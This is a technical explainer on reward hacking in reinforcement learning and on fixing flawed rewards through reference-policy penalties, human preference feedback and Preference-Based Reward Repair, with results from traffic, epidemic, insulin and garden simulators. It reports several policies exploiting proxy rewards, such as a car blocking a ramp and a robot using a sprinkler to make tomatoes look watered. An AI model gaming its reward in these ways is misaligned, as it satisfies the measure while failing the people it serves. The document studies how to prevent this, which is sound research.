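Developers of language models usually guard against this by keeping the new policy close to an existing one that behaves acceptably, called the reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, in which training raises the learned reward while keeping the model near its starting point. Developers can apply the same restraint to a handwritten reward without any new judgements.

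Laidlaw and colleagues explain why keeping a new policy close to a reference policy can work. Their definition of reward hacking starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, as represented by the reference policy. In the highway example, the reference policy is a model of human driving. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so we can't use the correlation to judge a car that does. If the new policy stays in situations familiar to the reference policy, a higher proxy reward should still mean a higher true reward.

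They proved a lower bound on the improvement:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D))

The gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation, and r is the correlation. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's experience departs from the reference policy's. For each pair of situation and action, the ratio is how often the pair occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the reference policy. D is the average of this ratio over the new policy's experience, minus 1.

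Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. But if the new policy spends half its time parked on the ramp, where human drivers spend 1/10,000 of theirs, D is about 2,500. The proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 30 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √D from the proxy reward during training.

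Language-model developers usually penalise only differences in actions. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, this is equivalent to penalising differences in the situations visited, but over a long task, small differences in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in the insulin simulator, with the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised the cost of treatment. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, yet the patient's blood glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the situations visited would have detected this drift.

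The table gives the true reward in three simulators, where numbers closer to zero are better. Each is the median of five training runs.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
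| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. Only the penalty on situations and actions clearly improved on the reference policy in all three tasks, and the improvement in the epidemic task was small. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A team that doesn't know the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

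The method depends heavily on the reference policy, since a policy that stays close to a poor one will remain fairly poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it with poor reference policies, including one that watered only some of the tomatoes in a small simulated garden. Repairing the reward worked better in those tests.

### Setting hard limits

A hard limit forbids a behaviour regardless of the reward it would earn. On the highway, an operator might rule that no automated car may stand on a clear ramp for more than ten seconds. This makes sense when the law or basic safety already fixes the limit. In general, though, Laidlaw and colleagues object that limits only shift the problem from writing a good reward to writing good constraints.

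He and Dragan had seven checks for bad driving and deliberately kept them out of the reward. Slamming on the brakes is normally bad but right when there is an accident ahead, and such exceptions are hard to list. The checks also missed tailgating. In several of the scenes the experts rated worst, the car passed every check, sometimes by narrowly avoiding a collision.

### Which option fits the fault

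Designers can first check whether the reward lacks a term or only weights its terms badly, by ranking a few trajectories and looking for weights that reproduce the ranking. If the ranking is reliable and no weights come close, a term is probably missing, and further tuning of the weights will not help. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, missing or substituted terms lowered the true reward more often than bad weights did.

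If a program can check success, designers should use that check before asking people for feedback. In the highway example, an operator who can measure journey times can use them in the reward instead of mean speed, and needs no human judges. Sometimes success is too rare for a policy to learn from directly, as when a robot earns a point only for finishing a long task, but designers can still use the check to find which of several handwritten rewards produces the best policy.

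Where no such check exists, a good reference policy lets a team keep using an imperfect reward while people gather judgements. The number of judgements limits what the team can learn from them. In Lunar Lander, 148 comparisons were enough to set eight weights, but a neural network could not learn the hopping robot's whole reward from thousands. A team that can collect only a few hundred should therefore use them on the part of the reward it suspects is wrong.

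Preference feedback is the wrong tool when people cannot see what matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.78 with benchmark scores for simple handling tasks, but only 0.36 for tasks that involved caring for a patient. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A force sensor would detect that at once, but someone watching a video might well prefer that clip.

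## Collecting human judgements

Before collecting judgements, a team has to decide whom to ask, what to show them, what kind of answer to request, which cases to ask about and how many answers it needs. It also needs a theory of what the answers mean, because a system built on the wrong interpretation can learn the wrong reward even from honest answers.

### Whom to ask

In the highway example, the judges could be passengers, drivers held up at the ramp, the operator's engineers or paid workers who have never seen the road. Researchers usually ask paid workers or answer the questions themselves. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used only answers from its own authors, who argued that control tasks need expert judges and that crowd workers' answers can be noisy.

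For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. They tested three ways of preparing workers to judge clips of a simulated car making a left turn. Some workers saw only a description of the task, some also saw five examples with the researchers' explanations, and some got both and had to pass checks against the researchers' own answers. Each addition improved the workers' accuracy. Workers given all three agreed with the researchers 98% of the time, though passengers might judge the turns differently. The 98% is partly due to the checks, which discard answers from people who disagree with the researchers.

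Preparing the judges also helped in work on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early project in which researchers picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid judges only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. A later team gave its judges detailed instructions, regular feedback and a way to ask questions. Its researchers agreed with the judges 77% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (73%).

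### What to show

Judges can assess only what they see. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a simulated robot that learned behaviour that looked right only from the judges' camera angle. In the highway example, a clip that shows the main road but not the ramp would make the blocking car look harmless. The start and end of a clip also tend to influence people more than the middle, and people may choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain.

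Extra information on the screen can also change people's answers. In a study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return shown above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. But on close calls, seeing the returns probably made their answers match the true reward more often than they would in a working system, where nobody knows the true return.

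### Which form of answer to request

| Form | Highway example | What it gives | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two clips | An ordering, without the size of the difference | Favours whatever is visible in a short clip |
| Rating | Score a merge from 1 to 5 | A level for a single clip | People use the scale differently and compare with what they saw recently |
| Marked segment | Mark where a drive went wrong | The location of a fault | Favours short-term actions that are easy to judge |
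| Takeover | An operator accelerates for the car | A bad action and a better one in the same situation | Covers only situations that worried the operator |
| Survey answer | Ask passengers about the journey | An opinion of the whole experience | Depends on wording, memory and who replies |
| Reaction | Record frowns or complaints | Many signals with no extra effort from people | The cause of the reaction is uncertain |

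Pairwise choices are the most common form of judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues consider them more consistent than ratings, because the judge can see what each clip is being compared with. However, each choice carries little information, so a reward model can easily credit the wrong feature. If every merging clip happened to show a sunny day, the model might learn to reward sunshine. Clips are also hard to compare when they begin in very different traffic. Marking moments within a single drive avoids that problem.

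Ratings and survey answers suit cases where there is no natural pair to compare. Waymo has used ratings for driving, and Meta has used survey answers for its recommendation feeds. However, people may answer a survey question without having a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in AI training.

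A program must learn how to interpret people's reactions before it can use them as feedback. In one method that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, researchers first pay people to pursue a known goal and record their faces and gestures as they watch a system help or hinder it. The program learns which reactions go with good outcomes, then uses what it learned to interpret reactions when the goal is unknown.

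*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, while a correction always involves two that start in the same place. But the proof is about a complete set of reliable comparisons, so it is of limited help to a team that can collect only 200. Kaufmann and colleagues report that demonstrations are more informative when people act very reliably, and comparisons are more informative when they do not.

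A team can also combine several forms of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trains reward models on ratings by reducing the squared error between predicted and actual scores. It converts corrections and demonstrations into comparisons, in which the corrected version is preferred to the original and the demonstration is preferred to random behaviour.

### Turning a takeover into comparisons

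When an operator takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise, so half of the comparison is missing. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill the gap with a prediction. Their method works as follows:

1. Once a second, a program predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen.
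2. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes control for those ten steps.
3. The program records that the person's action was better than the car's in that situation.
4. It copies this comparison to the first four predicted situations, assuming that the same correction would be right there too.
5. Training makes the person's action more likely than the car's in all of these situations. It also teaches the policy to imitate the person's driving.

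The training in step 5 uses a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log π(a) − log π(b))))

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in the given situation, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The formula uses the policy's probabilities in place of returns, so the method needs no reward model. A team that wanted to correct a reward could instead fit a correction term to the same comparisons.

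Step 4 is the risky one because the right action can change quickly. If a person steers left to avoid a traffic cone, steering left may be wrong half a second later. Copying the comparison further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations but makes the copied answers less accurate. In tests, success rose as copied steps increased from two to four, then levelled off and fell.

With a real person supervising a simulated car, the method took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps of driving, 2,900 of them under human control. The policy then completed 76% of test drives without help. The next best method completed 46% after 4,900 steps of human control, and the human driver completed 95%. In further tests with a trained neural network in place of the person, the full method completed 81% of drives, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for the comparisons alone, so the comparisons helped only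 when added to imitation.

Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the right correction, and they have not tried the method on a physical vehicle or robot. Operators can also miss faults that look safe. For example, an operator watching for crashes might never take over from a car parked on the ramp.

### What a comparison means

Researchers call the Bradley–Terry model the partial-return model when it compares clips by their returns, because a clip covers only part of a trajectory. This model does not account for what happens after the clip ends.

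Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination, now five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be evenly split between them, though most people would surely choose the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

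regret = V(start) − (return of the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest return still available from a given position. At the start V is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the destination, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the same S-shaped curve gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

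The difference matters for safety. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes the wall with a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first car higher because only the second has lost points so far, whereas the regret model ranks the second higher.

When outcomes depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decisions. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins and the return is high.

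To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game with rewards in dollars, then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57%, respectively, to the answers people chose. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

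The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a reward that led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always did.

The partial-return model has a further weakness in tasks that end when the system reaches a goal. If the van gained a point per step instead of losing one, the model would predict the same choices between clips of equal length, but the best policy would be to avoid the destination forever. Regret distinguishes the two rewards, but it is harder to calculate because the best behaviour changes whenever the learned reward does. Using regret also relies on judges recognising good decisions, which they may not be able to do in unfamiliar tasks.

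*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the system assumes they judge by partial return. The system then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available and treats that number as the reward.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A team can try to change how people answer instead of changing the preference model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this in the delivery game. Showing people each clip's return or regret moved their answers towards the preference model based on that quantity, but calculating either one requires knowing the true reward.

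Teaching people to calculate return or regret also worked, with ten people in each group. The researchers then taught new groups in the delivery game and had them judge a different game. People taught to use return still did so, but the answers of those taught regret matched it no better than untrained people's answers did. The regret group also reported more difficulty concentrating. Both groups' answers still led to good rewards more often than those of untrained people.

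The easiest method was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on how closely answers followed regret. In a version of the game that involved luck, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging instead moved people towards regret. A team that changes its wording should therefore test the new version on a few people first.

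### Which cases to ask about, and how many

A common way to choose which pairs of clips people should compare is to train several copies of the reward model on the same answers and pick the pairs for which their predictions differ. Suppose three copies give the first clip in a pair a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred. Whichever clip a person prefers, the answer will be evidence against at least one copy. For another pair, all three copies give 50%. The average prediction is the same, but every copy rates the clips as about equally good, so a person will probably find the choice hard and the answer will do little to improve the model. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that average entropy, a popular measure of uncertainty, favours the second kind of pair.

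They also say that questions should concern behaviour that the current policy still produces, differ from one another and be easy to answer. Very early clips can be so bad that comparing them makes little sense.

Choosing questions by uncertainty has often, but not always, beaten random selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several such methods on the answers that Yuan and colleagues had collected from crowd workers, and none beat random selection. The paper suggests that the workers' preferences differed, which a method designed for a single judge cannot represent. A team with many judges could therefore start with random pairs from recent behaviour and add cases where its tests have found a fault.

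The number of judgements collected depends on how much the system has to learn from them. For *Preference Transformer*, the researchers gave 100 to 1,000 judgements per task, which usually took ten minutes or less and never more than two hours. They used 300 to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips. Yuan and colleagues used 2,000 per Atari game, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite projects that used from tens of judgements to millions.

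### Disagreement and mistakes

Even after screening, judges often disagree. In one language-model project described by Kaufmann and colleagues, screened judges agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement.

How often two people disagree differs from how often each is wrong. If every question has a right answer and two people each get it wrong independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 25% implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. That error rate is high enough to matter, since earlier work cited in the same paper found that error rates of 10% could significantly harm the learned behaviour. In the paper's own tests, some older methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular tasks as errors rose from none to 20%.

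Some apparent errors in human feedback may be differences of opinion. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human answers contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% of the time in one simulated robot-hand task and 55% in another. The paper treats these answers as noise. But random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time, so people may have been judging something the benchmark does not measure. People can also have lasting disagreements about what they want, which better instructions will not resolve.

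When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent judges from language-model data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing uncertain answers is less clearly useful. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a project where it generally did not improve the reward model, perhaps because the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality. Judges' standards can also drift, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and regular audits to detect this.

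### Simulated judges

Asking people is slow, so many researchers test their methods on simulated judges. *B-Pref* (2021), a widely used set of tests, added simulated judges that make mistakes. Some call close pairs a tie, some reverse a fixed share of their answers, and some give too much weight to the end of a clip. Methods available at the time learned fairly efficiently from a perfect judge but did poorly with more realistic ones. Researchers still use judges like these. *TREND* (2025) reversed 20% to 40% of the answers at random, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapted the types of mistake used in *B-Pref*.

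A perfect simulated judge makes the learning problem unrealistically easy because it judges by partial return, as the standard reward model assumes. In *Preference Transformer*, people and the simulated judge often disagreed about clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, partly because the simulated judge did not account for the robot's direction. When trained on human answers, two older types of reward model led to average scores of 20 and 24 on the maze tasks and the paper's new model led to 49, compared with 59 for the true reward. On some easier tasks, the older models did better with simulated answers than with human ones, so tests with simulated judges could have made them look more reliable than they were.

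Human answers can also be more useful than simulated ones, as Christiano and colleagues found in Enduro. Yuan and colleagues trained simulated cars on three driving tasks. Policies trained on crowd workers' answers succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for simulated answers and 70% for a carefully handwritten reward. Most of the advantage over simulated answers came from left turns, where the success rates were 70% with human answers and 52% with simulated ones. These averages come from only three training runs.

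This uncertainty affects much of the evidence on correcting rewards, since the tests of both ITERS and reward repair used simulated judges. Both methods may need a very different number of answers from real people.

### AI judges

AI models can also compare the behaviour. For TREND, researchers showed pictures from two clips to a model that can interpret images, along with a description of the task, and discarded the pair if the model rated the clips too similar. *PrefCLM* (2024) combined the judgements of several language models. Robots trained on the combined judgements did as well as or better than robots trained with simulated judges that experts had tuned. In a study with ten people, letting users add their own input made the robots' behaviour more personal and the users more satisfied. But the main comparison was with simulated judges, so it does not show that language models can replace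 people.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) compared an AI judge of text trained on human answers with one trained on AI-generated answers. The judge trained on human answers did no better on a standard test. However, some other reward models trained on the same human answers scored slightly higher, so the result may depend on how a model uses them.

AI judges can be inconsistent in some of the same ways as people. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which both human and AI judges often gave ratings that implied different preferences from their rankings.

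## Learning a correction from comparisons

Once people have compared enough trajectories, a program has to turn their answers into a change in the reward. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed, keeps the handwritten proxy reward and trains a neural network, g, to supply the correction term:

corrected reward = proxy reward + g(situation, action, next situation)

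The network outputs a number for every step. The discounted sum of these numbers along a trajectory is the change in that trajectory's return. Before any feedback, g is zero everywhere. People only say which of two trajectories is better, not which steps were at fault, so training has to identify where the proxy reward went wrong.

### Two repairs that fit the same answer

In the highway example, suppose the proxy reward gives blocking the ramp a return of 12 and merging a return of 10, the same two-point gap as earlier. A person prefers merging, but the proxy reward gives that choice a probability of only 0.12.

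A correction of −5 to the blocking trajectory lowers its return to 7 and raises the probability to 0.95. A correction of +5 to the merging trajectory raises its return to 15 and gives the same probability. Both corrections leave the same gap between the returns, so we cannot tell from this comparison which one is right. Asking more people about the same two trajectories would not resolve this.

The choice affects what the system tries next. Suppose the car could also speed up early and join through a gap well before the end of the ramp. This early merge has a proxy return of 11, and people would like it best, but nobody has seen it yet. If training raises the return for ordinary merging to 15, the next policy will merge in the ordinary way and judges will never see the early merge. If training instead lowers the return for blocking to 7, the early merge will have the highest return of the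 three, so the next policy will try it.

### The three parts of the loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For reward repair, it has three parts:

loss = fit + λ₁ × agreement penalty + λ₂ × disagreement penalty

The fit is the standard part, used in nearly all preference learning. For each comparison, it adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the corrected reward gives to the person's answer. An answer with a probability of 0.12 adds 2.13, and one with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05.

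The agreement penalty applies to comparisons that the original proxy reward already ranked as the person did. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over those pairs, where g(A) is the total correction to trajectory A. The penalty keeps the correction close to zero on both trajectories because it assumes that a reward that ranks them correctly also scores them correctly. This assumption is often false. For example, the driving reward with a crash penalty of 1,000 ranked its three drives correctly but still allowed a crash every kilometre.

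The disagreement penalty is the average of g(preferred trajectory)² over the comparisons that the proxy reward ranked in the wrong order. Changing the reward of the trajectory that the person rejected does not increase the penalty. In the highway example, this determines which of the two repairs is chosen. The table assumes that the proxy ranked only the blocking pair wrongly and that λ₂ is 1. It omits the comparisons on which the proxy and the person agreed.

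| Correction | Probability of the person's answer | Fit | Disagreement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Raise merging by 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 25 | 25.05 |
| Lower blocking by 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Raising the return for merging by 5 would give a far higher loss than making no correction, so training lowers the return for blocking instead.

The same penalty helps locate the fault within the trajectory. Both trajectories contain ordinary driving, so lowering the reward for it would also lower the return of the merging trajectory, which would increase the penalty. The correction therefore tends to lower the reward for something that only the blocking trajectory contains, such as standing still on a clear ramp. This is not guaranteed, because the penalty applies to the total for a trajectory, so a mistaken +3 on one step and −3 on another would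 cancel out and add almost nothing to the penalty.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the loss for over-optimistic proxies, which never give a step less reward than the true reward function would. They argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve such proxies. For example, a designer may underestimate how a small reward adds up over a long run, or fail to foresee a bug that the system can exploit.

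Because some proxies are not over-optimistic, both penalties shrink as the judge gives more answers. The researchers set λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of comparisons on which the reward's ranking matched the judge's. After ten such comparisons, each weight is 1, as in the table, and after 1,000 it is 0.01. At 0.01, raising the return for merging by 5 adds 0.25 to the loss instead of 25, so a modest number of answers favouring the increase can outweigh the penalty.

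### Training, asking and refitting

Reward repair compares the system's current policy with a reference policy. Each round has five steps:

1. The system trains a policy on the current corrected reward. In the first round this is simply the proxy reward, so the policy will probably hack it.
2. The program records k trajectories from that policy and k from the reference policy.
3. A judge compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, which gives k² answers.
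4. The program resets g and fits it again to all the answers collected so far.
5. The next round begins with the new corrected reward.

Here the reference policy only supplies something to compare with, and the new policy is free to leave it behind.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an artificial case in which one comparison is enough. A system chooses once among n actions. The proxy gives its highest reward to a bad action and its second highest to the best action. The reference policy takes a mediocre action that is better than the bad one. One comparison moves the bad action below the mediocre one, which leaves the best action ranked first. Choosing pairs at random would take n/2 comparisons on average to include the bad action, or 50 if there were 100 actions.

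They also describe a case in which the method gets stuck, which the highway example can illustrate. After the first repair, the policy makes the early merge, with a return of 11, and people prefer it to the reference policy's ordinary merge, with a return of 10. The proxy ranks this pair correctly, so the agreement penalty keeps both scores unchanged and the policy stops changing. Now suppose people would like it even better if automated cars on the main road slowed down to open a gap, but the proxy gives that behaviour a return of only 8. The policy will never try it, so people will never have the chance to express that preference.

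### What the theory guarantees

The full version of the method has a fallback for such cases, which it takes from Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*. They studied a learner that runs two policies in each round and finds out only which of the two resulting trajectories a judge preferred. They measured its regret, which in this setting means the total shortfall over T rounds:

regret = sum over rounds of (score of the best policy − average score of the two policies run)

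With the fallback, the program keeps track of every policy that could still be the best, given the answers so far. It scores each pair of these policies by how much they differ in ways that past comparisons have revealed little about. The pair with the highest score is the most informative. If the current policy and the reference policy are both still candidates, and their score is close enough to the highest, the program compares them. Otherwise it compares the most informative pair. A constant C₁ sets how close the score must be. With C₁ = 2, it must be more than half the highest score.

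For this version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ C₁ × K × √T

where K is a constant that depends on the problem. If regret were 100 after 100 rounds, growth at this rate would bring it to about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the average shortfall per round would fall from 1 to 0.1. Apart from constants, the bound is the same as the one that Pacchiano and colleagues proved for a method with no proxy reward. The theory therefore shows that using the current policy and the reference policy does little harm. It does not show that starting from a proxy saves any comparisons.

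The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- A trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of features that the program already knows.
- The judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to those returns.
- The features and their weights stay within known limits.
- The program knows how the environment responds to each action. A second bound drops this assumption, but it applies only to a finite number of situations and actions and gets looser as that number grows.

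The bound does not cover the version that the researchers tested on traffic, epidemics and insulin. They set C₁ to zero, which removes the fallback, so the program always compares the current policy with the reference policy. Keeping track of every policy that could still be best is impractical when the reward is a neural network.

In a separate check, they ran the version with the fallback on three tiny random problems, each with six situations and three actions. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of 50,000 rounds. But they had to make the program's allowance for uncertainty much smaller than the theorem requires, because with the theorem's value the program would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible time.

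Another theorem does apply with C₁ at zero. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a judge who makes no mistakes and compares trajectories by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. The final policy is then at least as good as the reference policy, whether or not the proxy was over-optimistic. This guarantee is useful if the reference policy is a competent driver but means very little if it is a bad one, and it doesn't rule out getting stuck at a policy that is worse than the best one.

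### Tests in four simulators

Three of the four test tasks were the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators that other researchers had used to study reward hacking. The fourth was the small simulated garden.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards mean speed instead of short journeys | Imitates a few drives by a standard model of human drivers | 361 |
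| Epidemic | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Garden | Rewards visits to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program simulated all the human judgments. It sampled each answer from the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true reward, which is exactly how the fit assumes a judge behaves. Such a judge rarely makes mistakes when one trajectory is much worse than the other, as is usually the case when one policy is hacking.

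The judge compared whole trajectories, or thirds of them in the insulin task. The researchers avoided short clips because people tend to judge those by the quality of the decisions, and calculating that quality in these simulators would have taken too much computing. They acknowledge that long trajectories make it harder to find the step at fault. The judge also discounted each successive step by a factor of 0.99. An insulin comparison covered 1,920 steps, so about 99% of the weight fell on the first 460. A doctor reading the same record would be unlikely to give so little weight to the last three-quarters.

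Making this many comparisons would be a serious burden for real judges. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one round of the epidemic task would take one person five to nine hours, and the record of a whole epidemic surely takes longer to judge than the two-second clips those contractors judged. However, the 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 trajectories. A team could ask people to rate or sort the trajectories and derive the comparisons from the results, though the researchers did not test this.

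They compared reward repair with five alternatives:

- training on the proxy reward while staying near the reference policy, with no comparisons
- learning a whole reward from comparisons
- learning a whole reward while staying near the reference policy
- learning a correction using the fit alone, as in *Residual Reward Models*, which limits the size of the correction equally in both directions
- learning a correction using the fit alone while staying near the reference policy

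After two rounds, reward repair clearly outperformed all five alternatives in every task except traffic, where it did about as well as learning a whole reward. Two rounds took 722 comparisons each for the garden and traffic tasks, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the epidemic. By the end of the tests, reward repair had matched or beaten all five alternatives in every task, and its policies were better than the reference policy in all four.

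It was also steadier in every task except insulin. With the other methods, performance often rose after one round and fell after the next, because a small change in the learned reward can produce a very different policy. A team without the true reward would have no way to tell when to stop.

The garden is simple enough to show why the alternatives failed. After 1,800 comparisons, the system that learned a whole reward had seen many pairs in which the better trajectory visited more tomatoes. It learned to reward standing on a tomato's square, although only the first visit waters the plant, and its policy stayed on one square indefinitely. The system that learned a correction with the fit alone had a policy that headed straight for the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. In the comparisons, trajectories that passed more of those tomatoes were better, so the correction raised the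 reward for that part of the garden and the policy never explored the rest.

These results came from three training runs per method. The researchers later added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine, though they ran fewer rounds than before outside the garden task. In every task except traffic, reward repair had a statistically significant lead over all the alternatives at some point. Once the comparisons had begun, no alternative was significantly better than reward repair in any task.

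Some of the set-up favoured the alternatives. The researchers used the true reward to choose how closely the policies should stay to the reference policy, and gave reward repair no such help during its runs. But they chose the learning settings for g, such as its learning rate, using comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. They did the same for the networks that learned whole rewards, so the comparison between methods is still fair. A working team could not tune the settings this way and might get worse results from all of the methods.

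### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers tested the loss and the choice of comparisons separately. When they kept the comparisons with the reference policy but trained g with the fit alone, performance was less stable and lower on average in all four tasks. In the garden, the cause was the problem described above for the highway. In the early rounds, people usually preferred the reference policy's trajectories, so the fit raised the reward for the few tomatoes that the reference policy waters. The new policy then went to the same tomatoes and ignored the others.

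The other two methods that learn a correction still did not match reward repair when trained with the full loss, except in traffic. They did not compare the system's behaviour with the reference policy's in the same way as reward repair did.

In the traffic and garden tasks, either penalty was enough on its own. Removing the agreement penalty did more damage in the epidemic task, and removing the disagreement penalty did more damage in the insulin task. The insulin result is odd because the disagreement penalty is meant for over-optimistic proxies, and the insulin proxy isn't one, since it penalises the spending that keeps the patient healthy. The penalty may help for a reason other than the one that motivated it.

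In another test, half of the comparisons were between two trajectories from the current policy. This slowed early progress in the garden and epidemic tasks and worsened later rounds of the insulin task, but the epidemic policy eventually did better than with the standard comparisons. Once a policy has clearly overtaken its reference, comparing the two probably reveals little. A team might then do better to compare pairs of the policy's own trajectories, though nobody has yet worked out when to switch.

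### When the proxy or the reference policy is poor

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built and tested three new proxies that were not over-optimistic. In the garden, the proxy penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. Reward repair still reached nearly the best possible performance, but it needed more comparisons than before. In traffic, they removed the reward for speed, and a single round repaired the result.

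The epidemic proxy is a less convincing test. The researchers set its penalty for critical cases to one-twentieth of the penalty in the true reward. A smaller penalty can only raise a step's reward above its true value, so this proxy is over-optimistic by their own definition.

When the researchers replaced the garden's proxy with a random neural network, which contains no information about the intended reward, reward repair did not get close to the best performance. They suggest learning a whole reward, rather than repairing the proxy, when the proxy is this uninformative.

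The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little. Performance was largely unchanged with a randomly initialised reference policy, which had learned nothing about the task. The researchers conclude that the reference policy needs to visit situations and take actions that the current policy does not, and that a random policy will often be good enough.

That conclusion may not hold for every task. Suppose the reference policy on the highway drives so erratically that it crashes and has a return of 3. People would prefer even the blocked ramp, with its return of 12. The proxy ranks that pair correctly, so the agreement penalty would preserve the reward for blocking, which is what needs correcting. People may also struggle to choose between two terrible drives, while a simulated judge doesn't. A crude but sensible reference policy, such as one copied from a few human drivers, seems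 safer if a team can get one.

Unreliable answers do more damage. In the garden experiment, the researchers made the simulated judge less sensitive to differences in return. Cutting its sensitivity by 10% had no effect on performance, but cutting it by half lowered performance. With half the sensitivity, the judge is right only 75% of the time about a pair it used to get right 90% of the time.

### Training for longer on the corrected reward

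Every round of reward repair trains a policy for a fixed number of steps, so people only judge behaviour that appears within that limit. To check what happens beyond it, the researchers trained new policies on the final corrected rewards for traffic, the epidemic and insulin, using different random starts. With the usual amount of training, all three rewards led to nearly the best possible performance.

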